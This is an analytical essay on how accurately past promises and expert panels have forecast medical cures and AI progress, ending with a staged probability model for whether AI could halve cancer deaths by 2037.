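Trials take a long time to begin partly because knowledge moves towards patients in small steps. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, sorted 20 million papers by whether they dealt with cells and molecules, animals, or humans. Scientists working at one end of this range rarely cited work from the other. Only 38% of papers purely about cells ever led to a paper purely about humans, although his citation data were incomplete. Those that did took nearly nine years and about three steps, each a later paper citing an earlier one. AI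 agents that read across all these fields could take such steps much faster.

### Promises with a date

In December 1969 campaigners placed a newspaper advertisement with the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". They quoted Sidney Farber, the doctor who had produced the first remissions in childhood leukaemia, as saying "We are so close to a cure for cancer", and asked why the country shouldn't try to conquer the disease by 1976, the nation's 200th birthday. President Nixon did not set a deadline, but in January 1971 he called for an effort like the moon landing, aimed at "conquering this dread disease", and that December he signed the National Cancer Act.

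The American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Five-year survival has improved from 49% in the mid-1970s to about 70%. McNamee and Ledley report that research papers multiplied soon after the new money arrived, but the number of cancer drugs approved each year did not start to rise until about 16 years later. Farber wanted cancer research to be funded and planned like the moon programme. That programme's engineers already understood the physics, but in 1971 nobody knew which genes drive cancer.

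In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing" in about two years. People often misremember this as a promise of a finished vaccine. American volunteers received the first experimental vaccine in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. Making one that worked was far harder, because the virus mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of a vaccine within ten years, but no regulator has approved one. The best result so far came from a trial in Thailand, reported in 2009, in which a vaccine cut infections by 31%.

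In June 2000 President Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome and said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within 10 years, treatments starting perhaps 5 years after that, and "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in 15 or 20 years. By 2020 doctors were choosing some cancer drugs by a tumour's mutations, and genetics had produced new treatments for several rare diseases. But most patients with diabetes, heart disease or depression still received treatments that owed little to the genome. Collins was roughly right about when genetic treatments would start to appear, but much too optimistic about how many people they would help.

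Gene therapy, in which doctors add a working gene to a patient's cells, had its first approved trial in 1990. Japanese experts surveyed in 1992 forecast that by 2016 it would be "practically applicable to many gene-defect diseases". Progress stalled when an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in an American trial in 1999. The next year, French doctors reported restoring the immune systems of babies born without working ones, but several of the children later developed leukaemia because the added gene had switched on a cancer gene beside it. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and the FDA approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. The therapy therefore arrived at about the predicted time, but for only a few diseases.

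Investors lost a lot of money by investing in gene therapy too early. McNamee and Ledley tracked more than $5 billion invested in gene therapy companies before 2012. Most of it paid for technologies that were less than halfway to maturity, and none of it led to a product.

In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, who ran America's National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating "suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015. Annual cancer deaths in America rose from about 557,000 to about 596,000 over that period because the population grew and aged. The death rate for people of a given age fell by about 17%. At that pace it would take well over a century to cut the rate by 90%. This is the closest precedent for Amodei's promise in the investor video, because an expert with good access to the science gave himself about a decade.

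IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it would use Watson in a "mission aimed at ending cancer", starting with leukaemia. The hospital spent $62 million and shelved the project without using the system on patients outside tests. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in 2022. Watson's failure suggests that success at a famous test of intelligence can mislead people about how useful a system will be in medicine, but it is poor evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because Watson was far weaker than today's AI.

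Google founded the longevity company Calico in 2013. Google's chief executive, Larry Page, said companies should choose important goals "so 10 or 20 years from now we have those things done". More than a decade later, Calico had no approved drug, and its treatment for the nerve disease ALS had failed in a trial. The 20-year period Page mentioned ends in 2033, and he never promised a particular cure.

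The narrower promises were the most accurate. Heckler was nearly right about when testing would start, and Collins about the first treatments. Everyone who set a date for the end of a common disease was wrong by a wide margin, even where medicine made real progress.

### Successes that few people foresaw

Medicine has also done better than expected. In 1993 a large trial found that giving the HIV drug AZT early brought no lasting benefit, and many doctors despaired. Three years later, combinations of three drugs were suppressing the virus, and American AIDS deaths fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. The combinations included a new class of drugs that block protease, an enzyme the virus needs to mature. Chemists had designed these drugs using the enzyme's structure, which other scientists had worked out only in 1989.

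Imatinib, a tablet for chronic myeloid leukaemia, was another surprise. Its maker doubted it was worth developing because only a few thousand Americans get the disease each year. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on the higher doses.

The table shows how long five of the best-known successes took. The times in human testing are approximate and refer to one of the successful drugs.

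| Treatment | Starting point | Approval | Total time | Time in human testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV combination therapy | Virus found, 1983 | 1995–96 | 13 years | 3 years |
| Hepatitis C tablets | Virus identified, 1989 | 2013 | 24 years | 4 years |
| Three-drug treatment for cystic fibrosis | Gene found, 1989 | 2019 | 30 years | 3 years |
| Semaglutide for obesity | Hormone GLP-1 identified, 1983 | 2021 | 38 years | 14 years, at first for diabetes |
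| Imatinib | Abnormal chromosome seen, 1960 | 2001 | 41 years | 3 years |

Four of the five went through human testing in three or four years instead of the usual ten. This supports Amodei's view that very effective drugs get through trials quickly, though none came close to his figure of one year. Researchers could also see the benefit within weeks by measuring the virus in the blood, counting blood cells, or having patients blow into a tube. Doctors have no equally quick measurement they trust for Alzheimer's disease.

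The time before testing varied much more. Cystic fibrosis results from faults in a single gene, so when scientists found it in 1989, many expected gene therapy to follow soon, but it still hasn't. Instead, a company tested more than 200,000 chemicals on cells to find one that helped the faulty protein work. The resulting drug, approved in 2012, suited only about 4% of patients. A drug combination approved in 2019 suits about 90%, and the life expectancy of Americans with the disease has risen from under 40 around 2010 to over 60. People were right in 1989 that finding the gene would lead to a good treatment, but they expected the wrong kind and expected it roughly two decades too early.

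Weight-loss drugs had a bad reputation before semaglutide. Doctors prescribed a combination called fen-phen to millions of Americans until 1997, when the makers of two of the drugs used in it withdrew them because they could damage heart valves. Patients taking semaglutide, which imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, lost about 15% of their body weight in its main trial. In a later trial, it reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by 20% in overweight people who already had heart disease.

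Only the hepatitis C tablets are a cure in the strict sense, although some people on imatinib can eventually stop taking it. Even a decade with many such successes would at best bring most of the four diseases Amodei names under control.

### Forecasts by panels of experts

Individuals may make unusually bold promises to attract money or attention. Surveys of experts should be more measured, and researchers have checked how the predictions in a few of them turned out.

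In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. Richard Albright had a panel of experts score the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely (*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, 2002). Human hibernation for months or years was among the worst forecasts. Muehlhauser calculates that about 45% came true, although Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95% (*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, 2016).

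Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology every five years since 1971. In 2009, panels checked the predictions in the first five surveys. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the predicted developments had happened at least in part, with medicine among the better fields. *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, covered 1,596 predictions, mostly from the 1990s, and found about the same share.

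This is much higher than Kahn and Wiener's 45%, but the 2009 panels did not compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, so a development that came 15 years late still counted as a success. They were also generous about what had happened "in part". They gave partial credit for gene therapy for many genetic diseases in 2009, when neither Europe nor the United States had approved any gene therapy. They also gave it for working out how people age and using this knowledge to treat ageing.

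The experts' dates for controlling metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body, are an example of what the 70% figure can obscure. Surveys that asked the question in two fields have two dates.

| Year of survey | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
| 2009 | 2032 | 23 |

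In 32 years the predicted date moved back by 39 years. The 1992 experts also expected an HIV vaccine and average five-year cancer survival above 70% by 2003. Technical difficulty was the reason for more than three quarters of failed medical predictions. Cost, social resistance and lack of demand mattered more in fields such as energy and transport.

In the same surveys, experts also expected some advances to take longer than they did. Just before scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, Japanese experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would be possible in 2015. Of 13 predictions from 1992 that came true at least in part more than five years early, nine were in biology or medicine. Yokoo warns against assuming that a medical advance must take a long time. A survey reports the middle of expert opinion, so it can easily miss a breakthrough that only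 a few people see coming.

One old forecast was very accurate. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts when there would be an even chance of correcting hereditary defects by molecular engineering. Their median answer was 2000, the year French doctors reported their gene therapy results in babies with immune deficiency. But a quarter of the experts gave dates before 1989, and another quarter gave dates after 2015.

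The most relevant test is small. In 2001 the research organisation RAND asked American specialists how likely various advances were to be in wide use by 2021. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, had new panels score 17 of these forecasts, on Alzheimer's and heart disease. The panels rated 15 as close to correct or pointing in the right direction. But the scoring rules were lenient. A forecast that an advance was unlikely counted as close to correct if the advance hadn't happened and research was continuing. Some of the scorers had also sat on the original panels.

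The specialists gave five Alzheimer's advances chances of 30 to 40% each, so they should have expected about two to arrive. None did. If the five were independent, this would happen about 11% of the time even with accurate probabilities, so the specialists were at worst somewhat too hopeful. They did much better than a noted Alzheimer's researcher who believed in 2000 that doctors would soon have several drugs to slow the disease, and better than cardiologists who wrote that year that mechanical or pig hearts would be commonplace by 2009.

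The heart panel was wrongly certain that magnetic resonance scans would replace a common test in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. Both panels also missed important advances, including a way to replace heart valves without opening the chest. Shekelle and Goldman suspect this was because the panel included no specialist in such procedures.

Past medical forecasts are rarely checked against what happened. *Past speculations of future health technologies* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2017) collected 685 predicted health technologies from 15 studies published between 1986 and 2010. The studies' forecasts extended less than 12 years ahead on average, so many of the predicted dates had passed by 2017, but the accuracy of the predictions still needed testing.

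### Would more intelligence have prevented the delays?

Optimists can object that none of these cases involved a superintelligence, so the cases are no guide to how quickly one would deliver cures. Whether this objection works depends on what caused each delay, and the causes differ.

Some delays came from poor judgement. Around 1990, Pfizer funded work on GLP-1 as a diabetes drug but dropped it, partly because managers doubted that patients would accept another injection besides insulin. The first GLP-1 drug reached the market in 2005. A better adviser might have saved several years if the managers had listened.

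Other delays came from a missing tool. Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but couldn't get its genetic material to copy itself well in laboratory cells until 1999, which made it hard to test drugs. The solution was clever genetic engineering that required no new patients or long trial. A superintelligence might well have found it in a year or two. Much of the chemistry behind the cystic fibrosis drugs and imatinib looks similar.

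Mistakes about the human body are harder to avoid by reasoning alone. Merck's HIV vaccine had looked promising in animal tests, but the company stopped a trial in 2007 because the vaccine didn't work. Later analysis suggested that it had made some men more likely to become infected. In the French gene therapy trial, researchers knew in principle that an added gene could land beside a cancer gene, but they thought this very unlikely. The first leukaemias appeared about three years after treatment. A superintelligence might have judged the risk better and designed a safer virus to carry the gene, but doctors would still have had to follow treated children for years to confirm that it was safer.

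So greater intelligence would probably have removed much of the delay before human testing, but much less of the delay during it. Past totals such as 24 or 41 years are therefore a weak argument against Amodei. The three or four years that excellent drugs spent in trials are a stronger argument, because those drugs already had the large effects he expects from drugs developed with AI.

Supporters of every earlier campaign could also point to something new: the cancer research funding of 1971, the discovery of disease genes, the complete genome, computers that won at *Jeopardy!*. Each time, solving one problem exposed another. Sequencing a genome became more than 100,000 times cheaper in 20 years, yet the number of new drugs per research dollar, after a long decline known as Eroom's law, recovered only modestly.

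Unlike a sequencing machine, a superintelligence could also work on the next problem, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than in the past. But this does not support any particular date. The people who set dates in 1969, 2000 and 2003 mostly went wrong because of difficulties they didn't yet know about, some of which became apparent only in patients.

Amodei's deadline also leaves little time for new science. If AI sped up everything before trials tenfold, a new field of cancer research that began in 2027 would produce its first typical drug around 2037. Cures that arrive by 2036 would therefore have to come mostly from fields that are already well developed. In 2017 McNamee and Ledley expected the next cancer drugs to come from genomics, immunotherapy and perhaps gene therapy, so those fields would be a good place for an AI to start.

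## How well scientists and forecasters have predicted trials and AI progress

Most people who promised an end to cancer or AIDS gave a date without a probability, so nobody can say how sure they were. More recently, researchers have asked scientists and forecasters for percentages and checked them against what happened. Doctors who run clinical trials tend to be too optimistic about them, especially about how soon the trials will finish. People who forecast AI progress have lately underestimated it.

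### How to score a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers can also score each forecast separately with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone says there is an 80% chance of rain, the score is:

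- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry

A lower Brier score is better, and researchers average the scores over many forecasts. A forecaster who has no idea and always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Anyone who averages above 0.25 over many questions would have done better to answer 50% every time.

### Investigators on their own trials

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) tested how well lead investigators, who know their trials better than almost anyone, predict how those trials will go. They e-mailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials. The 740 who replied estimated the chance that their treatment would show a statistically significant benefit, that they would recruit as many patients as planned, and that they would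 finish by the planned date. By 2019 the team could check the result of 104 trials, the recruitment of 281 and the timing of 536.

| | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Score from always giving the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

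The investigators' predictions of whether the treatment would work scored no better than answering 50% every time. But the investigators had some ability to tell which trials would succeed. In a random pair of trials, one successful and one not, the successful trial's investigator had given the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The investigators scored poorly because they were too optimistic and too confident. More than a third gave a probability of at least 90% or at most 10%.

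The investigators did far worse on timing. A third were at least 90% sure of finishing on time, but only about one trial in seven did. The rate was hardly higher, at 14%, among trials whose investigators thought they would probably finish on time. A forecaster who gave every trial a 27% chance, about the share of registered trials that close on schedule, would have scored 0.14.

Only one in six investigators replied, nobody paid them for accuracy, and some may have felt obliged to sound confident about their own trial. Most of the trials were small and had no commercial sponsor, so drug companies may plan their large trials better. But personal involvement may not explain much of the optimism. In an earlier study that Benjamin and colleagues cite, neurologists also forecast trials poorly, and those who worked on the trials were no more hopeful about the treatments than outsiders.

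### Cancer researchers on other people's experiments

Scientists also put too much trust in laboratory results. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 cancer researchers about six attempts to repeat published mouse experiments. On average, the researchers gave each repeat a 75% chance of again finding a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance of reproducing the size of the effect. Five of the six repeats had results when the team scored the forecasts, and none had succeeded on either measure.

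The average Brier score for the forecasts of statistical significance was 0.55, and only 4% of the researchers beat 0.25. Researchers who worked on the same topic as an experiment scored slightly worse than those who didn't, though this could be chance. More confident researchers were less accurate, while those with stronger publication records did better.

Five experiments are a small sample, and if most of them had succeeded, the same forecasts would have looked accurate. Some of the repeats may have failed because the second laboratory couldn't copy the methods exactly, and critics considered two of the repeats uninterpretable. Still, experiments like these make up much of the literature that an AI would have to reason from, and experts in the field can't reliably tell which ones to believe.

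### AI models on trials

An AI that could predict how a trial would end might save companies years of work on treatments that would fail. In 2025 one team released TrialBench, a collection of 23 datasets for predicting different features of trials, and another trained an open language model called LLM4TOP to classify trial outcomes. Research on predicting trials has mostly measured how well a model ranks them. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, knows of no earlier study of trial outcomes that reports a Brier score, or that checks whether a model had already learned about the trials in training.

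Her own test, from November 2026, covered 675 Phase III cancer trials, about three quarters of which ran to completion. She asked four AI models for the chance that each trial would be completed. Across pairs of one completed and one stopped trial, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the completed trial the higher chance 92% of the time. The figure was 87% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 77% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

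Part of this success came from a clue in the trials' patient counts. After a trial ends, the public registry lists the number of patients who actually enrolled, and the median was 296 in completed trials and 96 in stopped ones. A simple statistical model trained on the trials' characteristics ranked 72% of pairs of trials correctly with this number and only 56% without it. The AI models depended on it much less, losing between two and five percentage points when it was removed.

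The models also had the advantage of remembering the trials. Fezzi gave them descriptions without the title, registry number or number of patients, and asked whether they recognised the trial. Claude returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, and even Gemini did so for 43%. When she gave the models only the registry number and title, they forecast about as well as with the full description.

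To remove the effect of memory, she looked at 136 trials that the registry listed as finished or stopped only after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025. Claude ranked 72% of pairs of these trials correctly and GPT-5.5 ranked 65%. The other two models ranked less than 60% correctly, which could be luck. Claude's training data ran until June 2026, so it could have included many of these outcomes. But Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was larger on the 43 trials whose outcomes were too recent for either model's training data, so memory probably doesn't explain the lead. Only nine of those 43 trials had stopped, too few to measure Claude's skill precisely.

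Claude's 72% shows real skill at predicting whether a trial will finish, which is different from predicting whether the drug works. Trials stop for lack of patients or money, and many that finish find no benefit. In Fezzi's full dataset, the registry listed poor results as the reason for only 16% of the stopped trials. When she counted only those as failures, giving every trial the same probability produced a better Brier score than any of the four models, until she corrected the models' probabilities statistically.

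The models were also too pessimistic, whereas the human investigators were too optimistic. The models gave the 675 trials an average completion chance of between 66% and 71%, but 75% were completed.

AI does better on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems now match superforecasters, people with the best records in past forecasting contests. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the test asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so AI can't rely on memory of the outcomes, which helped it with the cancer trials.

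Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and that the AI systems have kept improving while the humans have had no chance to answer again. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI has caught up on ordinary questions but doesn't think anyone knows yet whether it can make good conditional forecasts. A forecast of how many diseases doctors could cure if superintelligence arrived by 2030 is a conditional forecast.

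### Forecasters on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with the predictions of several groups, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
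|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
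| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores than most on both tests, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the best-known open problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. AI has since solved one, so his Brier score on that question is 0.86. He says he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then followed the faster trend, so the six errors in the table share a cause and aren't independent.

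However, the pattern began before Todd's 18 months. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual best score was 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were also fairly close on two programming and research tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. In mathematics, forecasters did well until scores jumped from about 40% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026.

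Some people also expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, has AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on measures they could quantify, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd's estimate is 70 to 90% of the predicted pace.

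Company leaders were slightly too optimistic as well. Todd thinks listeners should have assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If the same factor applied to Amodei's promise of cures in less than ten years, the cures would arrive between 2036 and 2056. But Todd derived his rule from predictions about what AI systems could do, and Amodei's prediction also depends on patients, hospitals and regulators.

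Todd and most other forecasters did correctly expect that AI would have no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. AI can therefore improve much faster than people expect while the rest of the world changes about as slowly as they expect.

### What forecasters now say about health

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what AI would do for health under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses until 2030. The table shows the experts' median answers.

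| | Recent figure | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Superforecasters and the public expected AI's speed to make less difference to deaths from the three infections.

The experts' forecast for life expectancy is modest, even if AI progress is rapid. They expect Americans to gain 16 years over the next 77 years, compared with about 13 over the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. In the institute's 2025 description of rapid progress, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Amodei, by contrast, thinks lifespans could double within about a decade of powerful AI arriving.

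The forecast for infections is closer to Amodei's, because he also expects poor countries to wait longer for the benefits. Combined deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria would have to fall by about 6% a year to reach 500,000 by 2050. HIV deaths have fallen about that fast since 2004, but malaria deaths have hardly fallen in the past decade, so reaching this pace for all three diseases together would be a big improvement. With slow AI progress, deaths would fall by only 1.5% a year, much more slowly than tuberculosis deaths have fallen recently.

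The panel disagreed much more about drugs. In 2025 the institute asked what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered by AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of the experts expected more than half of these sales in 2040 to come from AI-discovered drugs, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Members of the public with a better forecasting record tended to give lower answers, but the link was weak.

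The question counts a drug only if AI played a significant part and the work would probably not have happened without AI capabilities developed after 2022. This excludes older candidates such as the psoriasis drug zasocitinib. The figure for 2040 covers drugs approved in 2039. At today's median of ten years in clinical development, they would have to enter human trials in about 2029. The most optimistic quarter must therefore expect either AI to take over much of drug discovery within about three years or trials to become much shorter.

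### The trouble with the scenario question

A forecast that assumes rapid AI progress is more useful if people know how likely rapid progress is. The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of what had happened. The average expert answered 23%. In November 2025 the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although it had never asked the experts for that probability.

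The blogger titotal explained why the two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say it did, and if it doesn't, she still expects 20% of the panel to say it did. Her best answer to the institute's question is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%, although she gives rapid progress only a 20% chance. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so the 23% may mix answers to different questions.

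By early December 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal accepts this but thinks the institute should also have asked directly for the probability.

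Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, had earlier made a different objection, that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher. Labelling such a scenario "slow" may change people's idea of what is normal. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The software part looks much less ambitious now, since by April 2026 AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

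The mistake over the 23% does not directly affect the health forecasts, because the experts made them assuming a given scenario would happen. But nobody can use the 23% to combine the two life expectancies into a single forecast. And if the slow scenario already includes useful AI, the gap between 85 and 95 years understates what AI would add compared with no further progress.

### Where each record applies

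Predictions of cures need different corrections for different steps, rather than a single adjustment for experts being generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. Todd's figures are a good reason to expect very capable AI sooner than most forecasters say, but much weaker evidence that trials will be quick. The lead investigators' forecasts are a good reason to doubt any trial schedule that depends on everything going well.

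The errors in predicting AI progress and trials differ partly because the work is different. A developer who wants a better score on a maths test can spend more on computing, try again and learn the result the same day, but an investigator who needs 300 patients has to wait for them to fall ill, find the trial and agree to join. Designing a protein that binds to a target is much more like the maths test, so people may be underestimating AI there too. Recruiting patients and following them up is closer to what the investigators misjudged.

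It is less clear how to correct the panel's health forecasts. Its experts underestimated AI in mathematics, and they may be underestimating it in medicine for the same reasons. Having them assume rapid AI progress removes only part of any such error, because they still have to guess what such AI could do for patients. The panel has no track record on medical forecasts yet. Its question about drug sales in 2027 will be a weak test, since it covers drugs approved in 2026, and by mid-November the FDA had approved none discovered by AI. The result for 2030, which covers drugs approved in 2029, will be the first real test.

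## Building and checking a forecast of cures

Splitting a prediction into steps lets a forecaster correct each one separately. Amodei's promise in the investor video is a useful example because it names four diseases and a deadline of late 2036. But nobody could score it as it stands, because he set no threshold for "relics of the past" and gave no probability.

### Questions that someone can score

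A scorable question needs a number, a date and a published source that will settle it. The death rates below are age-adjusted to remove the effect of an ageing population. They are for 2037 because that is the first full year after the deadline.

| Disease | Question | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Will the US death rate in 2037 be at most half the rate in 2025? | A fall of 2% a year would cut it by about a fifth |
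| Heart disease | Will the US death rate from narrowed heart arteries in 2037 be at most half the rate in 2025? | Present trends would cut it by about a quarter |
| Alzheimer's disease | By the end of 2036, will the FDA have approved a drug that slowed decline by at least 90% in a trial of 18 months or more? | Lecanemab slowed it by 27% |
| Mental illness | Will the share of American adults with major depression in 2037 be at most half the share in 2025? | About 8% a year, higher than in the mid-2000s |

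Each threshold has to require more progress than present trends would bring. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation forecasts that the American death rate from narrowed heart arteries will fall by 49.4% by 2050. Whether that rate halves by 2050 would be a poor test of AI, because it may well halve anyway.

Halving the death rate is also much less than Amodei predicted. Shimabukuro cites a projection that cancer will kill about 626,000 Americans in 2026. At half the death rate, it would still kill more than 300,000 a year. So the chance that cancer nearly disappears must be lower than the chance that its death rate halves.

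In *Will age-adjusted cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the US go down*, a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 27 users together gave a 47% chance that the rate would fall by half before 2051. Halving by 2037 would also count, so anyone who accepts the 47% should give the earlier date a lower chance. A cancer survival rate above 95% is closer to what Amodei promised, and the site's users expect that in about 2056.

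Some outcomes are hard to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports an AI forecast that gave a 7% chance of the American rate of colds and similar infections halving by 2040. The forecast included the caveat that nobody routinely counts colds across the country, so even a real fall might be impossible to prove. Depression is only slightly easier to measure. The figure comes from a yearly survey, and it can rise just because people become more willing to admit to their symptoms.

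### Splitting the cancer question into stages

To halve the death rate in 2037, doctors would have to be treating large numbers of patients by about 2035, so regulators would have to approve the treatments by the end of 2034. Very effective drugs have usually spent three or four years in human trials. Even if researchers cut that to two years for these cancers, preparation and delays would add time, so they would have to find the treatments by about the end of 2031. To do that, they would need the AI by about the end of 2029.

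Curing one type of cancer would not be enough, because lung cancer, the deadliest, causes only about a fifth of American cancer deaths. The six deadliest types together cause a little over half. Even if the present decline continues, new treatments would have to prevent more than a third of the remaining deaths.

The inputs in the table are illustrations, not measurements. Each is the chance that a stage succeeds if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The last column shows the cautious forecast with only that input changed to its optimistic value.

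| Stage | Cautious | Optimistic | Cautious forecast with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most of a biologist's work by the end of 2029 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Researchers use it to find very effective treatments for the deadliest cancers by the end of 2031 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11% |
| The treatments pass testing and win approval by the end of 2034 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Enough patients get them to halve the death rate in 2037 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11% |

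Multiplying the inputs gives the two forecasts:

- Cautious: 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 7%
- Optimistic: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 40%

Neither forecaster gives an extreme estimate at any stage, yet one's final forecast is almost six times the other's. Testing contributes most to the gap because their estimates for it differ by the largest ratio. Raising an estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies the forecast by 1.75, whereas raising one from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies it by less than 1.3.

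So even if the two agreed completely about AI, their forecasts could still be far apart. If both were certain that capable AI would arrive in time, they would forecast 10% and 45%. Near certainty may be reasonable. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably be good enough to replace all the human researchers at an AI company during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. AI research is different from biology, but this forecast makes 0.7 look low.

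### Requiring all four diseases

Amodei promised the end of four diseases. The four outcomes aren't independent, because all four forecasts fail if capable AI never arrives, and faster trials would help with every disease. If they were independent and each had a 7% chance, the chance of all four would be 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. The table uses the same inputs for each disease and varies only what the diseases have in common.

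| What the four diseases share | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 42,000 | 2.6% |
| The arrival of AI | 1 in 14,000 | 3.6% |
| The arrival of AI, testing and treatment | 0.9% | 21% |
| Everything | 7% | 40% |

A forecaster who says only that the diseases are "related" could therefore mean almost any probability between 1 in 42,000 and 7%. The most plausible value probably lies between the second and third rows. Regulators can speed up all trials at once, but a prevention trial in Alzheimer's disease will still take years longer than a trial in a fast-growing cancer.

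The four also need different inputs. The chance of curing all four can't be higher than the chance of curing the hardest one. If someone gives a cure for mental illness a 2% chance, the chance of curing all four is at most 2%, however well the work on cancer goes.

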